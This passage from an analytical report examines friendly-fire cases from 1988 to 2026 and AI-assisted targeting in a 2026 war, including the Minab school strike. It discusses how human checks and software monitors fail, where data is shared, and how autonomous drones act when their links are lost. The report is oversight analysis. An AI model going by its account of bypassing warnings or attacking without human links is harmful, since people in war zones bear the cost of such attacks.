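On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system combined and displayed radar tracks, but people identified the aircraft and decided to fire.

Minutes earlier, Vincennes had been fighting Iranian gunboats that had shot at its helicopter, according to *U.S. warship downs Iranian passenger jet*. The Airbus then took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civilian and military flights, and headed across the Gulf. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter. Several checks could have corrected the mistake:

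- The airliner's transponder gave a civil IFF reply, but a sailor also reported a military code. That code probably came from another aircraft, because he had left his equipment set to query the area around the airfield.
- A sailor looked for the flight in a list of civil flights and missed it.
- The ship broadcast radio warnings and got no answer. Most of them went out on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor.
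- The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. It was climbing steadily and had none of an F-14's radar emissions. He assumed that Vincennes had a better picture than he did and kept his conclusion to himself.

The captain of Vincennes, Will Rogers, ordered two missiles fired, which hit the airliner about nine miles from the ship.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, he found that the crew had misinterpreted the Aegis data on altitude, speed and bearing. The aircraft was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, but the crew believed it was descending at the speed of a fighter. The investigators attributed the errors to stress in men who had not been in combat before.

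The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives an account less favourable to Aegis. The system first labelled the airliner as track 4474. It then matched the airliner to a track from Sides, kept the Sides number, 4131, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, his team answered that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the Navy jet, but the airliner was flying at about 360 knots.

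The first public statements may have contained the same mix-up. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior officer, initially announced that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour. That is consistent with the Navy jet's speed of 450 knots, or 518 miles per hour, whereas the airliner's 360 knots is 414 miles per hour, within the range that Fogarty later reported.

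The two explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies. If stress caused the error, crews need more realistic training, but if the reused number caused it, the software should not reassign a number that people are still using for the old aircraft. Saying "the display was correct" also leaves out that, although every figure was accurate, a captain who asked a sensible question got the answer for another aircraft.

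Memos in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) show that the Pentagon approved the findings and that the defense secretary ordered an administrative censure withdrawn. Crowe recommended that the ship's large screens show whether a contact was climbing or descending, which the crew had to work out from successive readings. The Navy also began a long research programme on decisions under stress.

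### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

After the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft enforced a no-fly zone over northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters there, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots thought they were attacking Iraqi Hind helicopters.

GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a long series of checks by people, with almost no automation involved. The most important checks were on board an AWACS, a large radar aircraft whose crew directed the other aircraft. It also carried an airborne command officer with authority to stop an attack.

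| Layer | Intended purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Daily flight schedule | Tell pilots which friendly aircraft would be flying | It listed the Black Hawks "as required", without times |
| Sweep rule | Keep other aircraft out until fighters had searched the zone | The Black Hawks were already inside |
| AWACS crew | Identify unknown aircraft and warn of friendly ones | The crew knew that the Black Hawks had entered but did not tell the pilots, who twice reported unknown contacts |
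| IFF | Identify friends | The fighters got no lasting reply, although the AWACS did |
| Airborne command officer | Stop a doubtful attack | He knew of the intercept, expected the pilots to ask for guidance and did not intervene |
| Visual check | Identify the type and nationality | Each pilot made one pass and looked for two to four seconds |
| Second pilot | Confirm the identification | He said that he saw two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as confirmation |

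The IFF failure remains partly unexplained. The Black Hawks were using a code meant for outside the zone, and the general who led the accident board concluded that this had prevented a reply. A later Air Force analysis found that the fighters should have displayed a reply whatever the code, given the settings the pilots described. The lead pilot first reported a friendly reply in the encrypted mode. He later said it had lasted about a second and dismissed it as an anomaly.

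Meanwhile, the AWACS crew had the correct identification on their own consoles for several minutes. Friendly replies from the same helicopters began about seven minutes before the attack, became more frequent, and then continued without a break for two minutes. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screen to tell apart.

The pilots also had time, because the helicopters posed no threat and were flying away from the security zone, a smaller area inside the no-fly zone that Iraqi forces could not enter. The mission director told GAO that the fighters could have gone back to Turkey, refuelled and returned before the helicopters left the no-fly zone. Some officials suspected that the F-15 pilots hurried because of a rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had made all the recent kills and were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. A longer decision time,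 such as the five-second minimum proposed for autonomous weapons, doesn't help if the people deciding don't want to use it.

The accident board described a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from headquarters and ended with the lead pilot misidentifying the helicopters and the second pilot failing to say that he had not identified them. GAO agreed with this chain of events but found that the board had not discussed the pilots' duty to report an unidentified aircraft to the airborne command officer. The board had also repeated testimony that this officer had no power to decide, although better-informed witnesses contradicted it. A court martial tried one officer from the AWACS and acquitted him.

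Two later studies tried to explain why so many checks failed together. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, blames "practical drift", in which each unit gradually adapts the written rules to its daily work. This causes no trouble while units rarely meet, but when they do, each expects the others to follow the rules as written. GAO's interviews support this explanation. Other Black Hawk pilots said they routinely used the wrong IFF code inside the zone and nobody had corrected them. The board's legal adviser said calling the airborne command officer "may not have been common practice" either.

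Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, analyses the same accident in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) as a failure of control. Anyone who controls a process needs an accurate picture of it and feedback that corrects the picture when it is wrong. The fighter pilots believed that no friendly aircraft were in the zone. The helicopter crews were on a different radio frequency, so they could not hear the pilots and correct them. On the AWACS, one controller was responsible for aircraft on their way to the zone and another for aircraft inside it, so each could assume that the other was looking after the helicopters.

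Drift is a reason to use a software monitor, since the monitor's limits stay the same until someone changes them. But Leveson's point applies to the monitor too, because it will approve the same attack as the pilot if it relies on the same wrong picture of the situation.

The armed forces made hundreds of changes. They put the helicopters' flight times on the daily schedule, fitted the helicopters with radios that could reach the fighters, and painted white stripes on their rotor blades. Every aircraft had to confirm by voice that its encrypted IFF worked before it entered the zone. The Air Force retrained and recertified all AWACS crews. Most of the immediate changes improved the information available to existing layers rather than adding new ones. This seems the right response, since the accident occurred under many layers that had poor information.

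### Patriot batteries in the Iraq war, 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles from trucks. During the invasion of Iraq its main task was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened their areas. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did.

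Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, two of the 11 Patriot engagements, or 18%, were friendly fire. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired at a Patriot battery that the pilot believed was Iraqi.

The first loss was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that, as the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The battery queried it by IFF and received no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

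Every layer had a weakness:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, so they were very broad. A descending Tornado fitted them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. The cockpit gave no warning, so the crew did not know that they needed to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF.
- The battery could query the encrypted mode but had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.
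- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It reached its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and did not see the wider air picture.
- The Tornado followed the published speed and height for returning aircraft, but whoever wrote that procedure had not allowed for the positions of the Patriots.
- The training taught crews to react quickly and to trust the system, not to recognise false alarms.

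The British board found that the crew had about one minute to decide, while Americans for Responsible Innovation gives a figure of less than ten seconds. The difference matters because a minute is long enough to call another unit if the radio works. The board also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

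Eleven days later, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a headquarters ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

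The Defense Science Board explains why such errors were likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days, and there were nine missile engagements, so there were more than 4,500 friendly flights for each real target. If the software had mistaken one flight in 4,500 for a missile, about half of its alarms would have been for friendly aircraft. A crew trained for heavy missile attacks would have had no reason to expect such a high share of false alarms.

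With about 60 batteries operating, the board estimates that there were millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, the two shootdowns amount to one error per million observations. Fuze designers accept that rate for a shell in storage, but in crowded airspace it resulted in three deaths in less than two weeks.

The board also found that the encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly". The problem had already appeared in training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

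John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led a study of the human side of the shootdowns at the request of the general in charge of Army air defence training. He identified two underlying problems. The Army had automated Patriot's functions without working out what was left for the operators to do, and the operators trusted the automation too readily. In his view, putting a person at the console achieves little unless that person knows the system well enough to tell when it is likely to be wrong. Learning the system that well takes years of practice, but the Army tended to train Patriot crews in fixed drills and then move them to other jobs.

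The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, repairs to the IFF system and protected return routes for aircraft. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Giving operators more control is the least certain of these remedies, because the operators who shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and the authority to hold fire, but had been trained not to use that authority.

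### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Western forces have since replaced the encrypted IFF of 2003 with a newer version, Mode 5. The American cruiser USS Gettysburg had several intermittent faults, including Mode 5 replies that did not appear on the display.

In December 2024, Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from missiles and drones fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. On the night of 21 December, the carrier's jets attacked Houthi targets, and the Houthis struck back sooner than the Navy expected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) uses the Navy's 152-page investigation to reconstruct what happened next.

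Link 16, the data network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, failed on Gettysburg for about three hours that evening. Commanders reassigned some of the returning jets to hunt drones, which surprised Gettysburg's captain. Some radio messages went unacknowledged. The cruiser's crew came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed, and labelled two F/A-18s still in the air as unknown. They then mistook one, which was approaching the carrier to land, for a cruise missile.

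Within about a minute the ship fired a missile at each of the two jets. The crew of the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The pilot of the second accelerated, and the missile burned out and passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how the layers had weakened before the attack:

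- The IFF had failed several times on the voyage, but the operators on duty did not know that it was failing that night.
- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its own helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- The radar aircraft overhead also had trouble with its radar.
- Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and had taken no part in planning the attack.

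A military lawyer on the group's staff was among the first to notice the mistake, when he saw that the supposed cruise missile carried a friendly track. One of the aircrews then radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch still gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. An immediate order might have prevented the second shot, although that shot came very soon after the first.

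The captain himself decided to fire. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that investigators found the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and concluded that people at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that nobody challenged the captain firmly enough. The Navy had removed him from command in January 2025. The admiral who signed off on the investigation wrote that he himself had failed to assess how much risk had built up from poor equipment and limited practice.

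The IFF fault was partly in the software, and the Navy found the same problem on its other surface warships. A second cruiser beside Gettysburg might therefore not have helped, which makes this a case of common-cause failure. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has started 15 training measures.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

In early March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. US Central Command attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), however, reports that sources told the Wall Street Journal that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired all three missiles. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait shortly before, and Kuwaiti forces were tense.

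*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, counts all three aircraft as friendly-fire losses. The official accounts identify who fired on whom but not which checks failed. If the sources are right about the Kuwaiti pilot, the case resembles the 1994 case more than the 2003 one, because a pilot misidentified an ally. In December 2026 American investigators were also considering whether friendly fire had brought down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter*.

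### What a software block could have stopped

The last column of this table is the author's inference. The investigators did not consider the question.

| Case | Layers that shared a data source | Who could have stopped the attack | Would a software block on stated limits have helped? (author's inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | The captain and his team relied on the same spoken reports and track number | The captain; USS Sides, by passing on its assessment | Probably, if it read the altitude and route of the selected track directly |
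| Black Hawks, 1994 | Both pilots relied on the lead pilot's identification and on IFF sets that showed no friend | Either pilot; the AWACS crew; the airborne command officer | Only if it had the AWACS's IFF data |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | The computer and the crew used the same radar track and missing IFF reply | The battery crew, by waiting; headquarters, with a better link | Not with the existing criteria; probably with a protected return route |
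| Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain and his operators used the same faulty IFF and data network | The captain; the group's watch officer, possibly before the second shot | Possibly, with a check that the IFF was working |

The Vincennes shootdown is the strongest case for an automated monitor. Aegis had correctly measured that the airliner was climbing, and the civil air corridor was on the map. Software that checked the track selected for attack would not have relied on a number spoken across a noisy room. But a hostile pilot could also climb along a civil corridor, so the captain would have wanted the power to override a block on firing. The airliner was still more than a minute's flight from the ship when the missiles hit, so he had some time for a second look, but it is harder to judge whether he would have changed his mind.

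In the Tornado case, a monitor that repeated the computer's test would have produced the same error, because the test's limits were too broad. A block on firing at aircraft that followed the published return procedure would have been more useful, but someone would have had to load that procedure into the battery. This battery did not even have the codes for the simpler IFF mode.

In the Gettysburg incident, a no-fire zone around the carrier's landing approach would have protected both jets, but it would also have protected a real cruise missile flying at the carrier from the same direction. A safer design would regularly query aircraft that are known to be friendly. If they stopped answering, the monitor would stop the crew from counting a missing reply as evidence of an enemy. The captain would still have had to decide what to do about an unknown object approaching the carrier, but he would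 have known that he had little evidence about what it was.

Other units nearby had better information in all four cases. Sides had identified the airliner, the AWACS had received the helicopters' replies, and the carrier's staff could see a friendly track. The British board thought that the Patriot crew would probably have recognised the Tornado if they had seen the wider air picture. A monitor connected only to the weapon's own sensors would have missed most of this information. To prevent such accidents, a monitor needs data from other units, but an enemy can jam the links that carry it, and those links failed without any jamming in 2003 and 2024.

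### Attacks that leave no report

Accident reports are a biased sample because investigators examine an attack only after every layer has failed. In the invented example with 1,000 proposed attacks, the better monitor and an alert operator together stopped 16 of the 20 wrong attacks. Investigators would examine the other four and find that both the monitor and the operator had failed each time. A reader of those four reports could easily conclude that neither was worth having.

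The same bias exaggerates shared causes. In the earlier model, two layers each fail once in 100 times, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause. The shared cause accounts for only 10% of each layer's failures but more than 90% of the cases in which both fail. One would therefore expect to find shared data in all four investigations even if the layers were independent most of the time. The finding is still a good reason to work on shared causes, since they produce most of the accidents that remain.

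Prevented attacks occasionally become known, usually because of a later disaster. About a week before the Black Hawk shootdown, another airborne command officer heard F-15 pilots preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft. He believed the aircraft was outside the no-fly zone and might be bait for a trap, so he told them to stop. They ignored several calls before he ordered them back to their patrol point or to base. His intervention prevented the attack, and the pilots complained about it afterwards. A later order reminded pilots to obey the command officer, but the accident board did not know of it. GAO described the episode three years later, only because the shootdown had killed 26 people.

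The third jet near Gettysburg is a similar case. The reason the ship did not fire at it could be a more useful finding than another list of errors. An alert sailor may have prevented the shot, or the engagement may simply have ended. The second jet survived because a missile ran out of fuel, so its survival is not evidence that any layer worked.

A long period without accidents is also weak evidence that layered controls work. Before the shootdown, aircraft over northern Iraq had flown more than 50,000 hours in over 1,000 days without a major accident. The layers may have been preventing mistakes, but it is equally possible that fighters had rarely met an unexpected helicopter, so nothing had tested the layers.

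Hindsight also distorts these investigations. An Air Force official counted more than 130 mistakes in the Black Hawk case, but nobody made a similar count for a day without an accident. The helicopter pilots, for example, had been using the wrong IFF code on ordinary days for some time. Without a comparison, it is difficult to tell which mistakes made the accident more likely and which were normal.

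The cases are also a selective sample. Three of the four involved the loss of a force's own or allied aircraft, which its commanders could not overlook, and the fourth killed 290 people on a scheduled flight. A mistaken strike on one lorry may get no investigation, and investigating even a notorious strike, such as the one on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, depends on evidence that the attacker may not control. Published findings are incomplete. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, the Navy removed many conclusions from the Gettysburg report, and the Pentagon refused to let GAO interview the officers who decided on punishments in 1994.

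Civil aviation reduces this bias by collecting confidential reports of near misses, and armed forces could do the same for weapons. They would need to log every attack that an operator or a monitor stopped and then find out, where possible, what the target was. Reviewers should also examine a random sample of attacks that appeared to go well. Some would be unnoticed mistakes, and the rest would show how often crews load the wrong code or skip a call without causing a mistaken attack.

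## Reports on AI-assisted and autonomous attacks in recent wars

By October 2026 the Pentagon had not released its investigation of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, the most closely examined AI-assisted attack of the year. Most public information about oversight in current wars comes from journalists, unnamed officials, arms makers and the warring governments. The best-supported claims rest on evidence that anyone can examine, such as satellite images. Matching accounts from several unnamed officials are weaker evidence, and a manufacturer's account of its own weapon is weaker still.

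### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Its planners used the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) explains that Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons and prepares strike plans. Maven also uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications.

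Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. This arrangement is closest to approval mode, although people approved places on a list rather than a vehicle on a live screen.

The figure of 1,000 comes from the force that carried out the strikes, and readers can infer little from it about how long anyone spent on each target. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but staff had approved targets before the war began. According to Bloomberg's reconstruction of the Pentagon inquiry, summarised in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the collapse of negotiations left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, which draws on the same investigation, adds that preparing a target list had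 taken several hours in earlier conflicts and that Maven reduced much of this work to minutes.

If "days" meant five 16-hour days, a single team checking targets one at a time would have had just under five minutes for each. Ten teams working in parallel would have had 48 minutes for each. The number of teams is not public, so readers cannot tell from the total alone how hurried each review was.

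Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This is the witnesses' informed opinion rather than a measured result.

The best-known figure for review time comes from Gaza. Israeli officers told journalists that they spent as little as 20 seconds reviewing each person flagged by a program called Lavender, according to Artificial Weapons, a website with no named author. The Israeli military disputes this description and says people applied judgment to every decision.

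### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's walls. Counts of the dead range from 156 (Amnesty International) to 182 (Iranian state media), and in every count, most were children.

Satellite images show that a wall separated the school from the base by 2016, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that an outdoor play area is visible in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. Munitions experts found that missile fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, and Just Security notes that only the United States is known to operate Tomahawks in this war.

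What happened inside the US military is less certain because it rests on unnamed officials. Their accounts to Bloomberg and CNN largely agree, and they describe failures in five layers:

- **The target record.** The main database still listed the site as a military facility. An analyst had noticed changes by 2019, but put the note in a separate system that did not feed the database.
- **Updating.** Analysts refreshed records of mobile and more threatening targets first and did not get to every fixed site, according to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*.
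- **Warnings.** The targeting system flagged some records as out of date. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays CNN's report that senior commanders approved some of these strikes anyway. Two of CNN's three sources said that they did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the school strike.
- **Human review.** Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, target planners, lawyers and commanders all handled the target. Confidence that it was military stayed high throughout.
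- **The civilian-harm team.** Central Command had cut this team from ten people to one before the war, and nobody on it reviewed the site.

This was a common-cause failure, since one wrong record misled almost everyone who relied on it. The warnings could still be right because they depended on the record's age rather than its content. They were similar to the freshness check on the brigade's drone, except that commanders could dismiss them.

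A firm block on old records would probably have saved the school. It would also have stopped many correct attacks, because much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Commanders in a hurry would have had a strong reason to switch it off. A better rule might have let them clear each warning only with a recent satellite image and the name of the person who examined it. The school had marked sports areas and its own entrance, so a careful look at a recent image had a good chance of revealing the mistake.

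### What part AI played at Minab

Early speculation was that AI had chosen the school. In March 2026, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who instead blamed people for supplying Maven with old data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that it was almost certainly an attack on given coordinates.

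Later reports describe a larger role for AI. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, says Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the attack, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. People involved in the inquiry said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory information. It is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence that its software failed.

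| Claim | Who makes it and what supports it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The database wrongly listed the school as military | Unnamed officials, to several outlets; satellite images show that the site had changed | Strong |
| Maven recommended the site for the first day's strikes | People involved in the inquiry, to Bloomberg | Moderate |
| Some staff relied on Maven to catch old records | People involved in the inquiry, to Bloomberg | Moderate |
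| Maven malfunctioned | No published evidence; Palantir denies it | Unsupported |
| AI decided on the attack without people | No published evidence; officials describe several human reviews | Very weak |

The earlier and later accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, Maven passed it on as designed, and some staff looked at it less carefully because they thought the software had checked it. This is the shirking Sagan warned about, since the staff and the company may each have thought the other was testing the intelligence.

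It remains unknown whether the school would have been on the list without Maven. The database had listed it as military for years, so planners working by hand could have chosen it too, though with fewer targets they might have had time to recheck it. The published accounts don't establish whether Claude ranked this target or drafted a justification for it. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) describes AI's role as unresolved.

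Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, show that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, its accuracy fell below 30%. These figures measure object recognition in images, so they do not explain the known error at Minab, which was a wrong label in a database. Even a perfect recogniser could not have corrected that label without a recent picture of the site.

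Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons not to attack it. Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The new checks could help if they draw on fresh images or on notes like the analyst's from 2019, but they will repeat the main database's mistakes if they rely on it alone.

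### Three attacks reported without a human link

The oldest of these reports concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, in Libya in 2020. A United Nations panel of experts wrote in March 2021 that such weapons had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters and supply vehicles. The panel said the drones were programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator. This describes a capability, and an operator may still have been connected during the attacks. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that the drones acted fully autonomously, and the panel did not confirm that they had. The report is therefore weak evidence that the drones chose their own targets, though it is fair evidence that they were used in Libya.

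In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described an attack by ten drones called "Terminators". He said they were cut off from their communications link and then used onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. Similar software certainly exists, but this direct claim of an autonomous attack comes from a developer with an interest in showing that such drones work, and Homeland Security News Wire cites no video, flight log or independent count. The claim therefore deserves less confidence than the main findings about Minab.

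The third report includes physical evidence. A Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and its wreckage contained an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna. Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. Without an antenna, nobody could have controlled it in flight, but an antenna could have broken off or burned in the crash.

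But a drone can guide itself without choosing its target. This one could have used its chip and cameras to compare the ground with a stored map and navigate to coordinates that a person had picked. It is also unclear whether the deaths were accidental, since the people who launched the drone may have meant to hit civilians.

### What still works after the link is gone

Without a link the operator can neither approve nor veto, but other layers can still act if the designers have put them on board:

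| Layer | After the link fails | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval given earlier | Remains valid until it expires | Changes at the target since the approval |
| Operator's veto or recall | Gone | |
| New orders and friendly positions | Gone | |
| Limits on area and time set before launch | Still work | A false satellite position, for the area; a faulty clock, for the time |
| Onboard identification and emblem checks | Still work | Camouflage, poor images, confident mistakes |
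| Self-abort | Still works if the drone has a safe place to go | Low fuel, or a design that continues the attack |

Suppose the brigade's drone lost contact at 02:20. It could still keep to its stretch of road, stop attacking at 02:40 and stay clear of mapped houses, but it would not receive word that a friendly patrol had entered the road at 02:25. If a school bus stopped beside the launcher, only the drone's own recogniser could detect it.

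Self-abort is the simplest protection, because the drone can break off its attack after losing its link for a set time. But an enemy with a good jammer can then stop every attack, which is the problem onboard AI is meant to solve. As a compromise, the Pentagon's 2021 guide lets a disconnected weapon attack only targets that a human has already selected. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the ten drones would not have met this requirement, because they identified their targets after losing contact.

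Matviyuk told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets his company's drones look for, because the rest are camouflaged. A crew that lowers the certainty threshold to find more of them will also get more false detections.

None of the three reports gives the drones' permitted area, time limit, list of targets or minimum certainty, so it is impossible to say whether these layers were missing, failed or worked as intended.

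### Why the reports give no error rate

An error rate requires the number of mistaken attacks and the total number of attacks of the same kind, and neither is known here. Dividing one school by 1,000 targets, which gives 0.1%, is therefore not a reliable estimate. The mistake in Minab became famous, but others may have gone unnoticed. The 1,000 targets are a military claim, and nobody has published how many of them Maven recommended.

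Later checks that might find more mistakes are also incomplete. In July 2026 KEYT carried a CNN report that the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the third and most thorough phase of the damage assessment at Minab, a phase the agency almost always carries out. If that can happen after a strike that killed more than 150 people, a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse may well get no assessment.

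The drone reports are too few and too selective to establish error rates. Even if all ten of Kokhanovskyy's drones were a fair sample and attacked soldiers correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. They are probably not a fair sample, because a developer has a strong incentive to announce successes. The Ukrainian government also has a strong incentive to publicise a Russian drone that kills civilians, so comparing the two cases would make Ukrainian drones look faultless and Russian ones highly error-prone, whatever their real error rates.

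There is also no public count of the schools and clinics that reviewers removed from the Iranian list before the war, which would show what the layers of oversight stopped. Armed forces seldom say which attacks involved AI. According to Airwars, the United States first did so for particular strikes in February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

### What speed and jamming remove first

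The target at Minab passed through all the usual human reviewers, but speed cut out the slower work that would have given them something new to consider, such as updating records and following up warnings. An armed force could therefore report truthfully that people had approved every target, even as those approvals became less informative. Requiring reviewers to spend a minimum time on each decision would not have corrected the target's record.

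The civilian-harm review was missing for a different reason. SAN reports that the administration had already eliminated about 90% of the Pentagon's work on civilian harm. The administration later refilled a handful of Central Command's posts to help with the war. A larger team might still have struggled to review more than 1,000 targets in a few days, but its job would have been to assess the risk to civilians rather than confirm that the site was military.

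Jamming first cuts a weapon off from its operator and from other units' latest information, while limits set before launch can survive. A force that expects to lose its links must therefore rely more on its maps, target records and orders, which haste had weakened before the Minab strike. A monitor with a 300-metre limit around every mapped school would not have protected the school in Minab if the monitor's map, like the target database, had shown a military base there.

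## Government rules and audits of whether the layers are in place

Haste weakened several layers before the strike on Minab, so it matters which layers American forces are allowed to drop and who has to agree. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023, contains the main rules for weapons that select or attack targets by themselves. Since then, officials have issued memos that put speed first, auditors have surveyed ten AI projects, and senators have tried to turn the rules into law.

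### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate", so the level can vary between weapons. A level that suits a ship's last line of defence would be far too low for a drone over a village. The lack of a definition also leaves auditors little to measure, since neither approval mode nor veto mode is compulsory.

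The rule on area and time is more concrete. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that fit what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. If jamming has cut the link, the weapon can't get that input, so it must end the engagement.

This is the closest the directive comes to requiring a safety monitor. But the directive does not require the monitoring software to be separate from the AI, so one program could in principle both propose an attack and judge whether the attack is within its limits.

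Trained operators must also be able to understand the controls readily, see the system's status, and tell which actions are theirs and which are the machine's. They must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Each service must certify that its operators have been trained to exercise judgment.

Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. After initial operational testing, any change to the software needs further tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that require new tests. A recogniser should therefore go back to the testers if it is retrained or if a brigade takes it to new terrain.

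### Which weapons need senior approval

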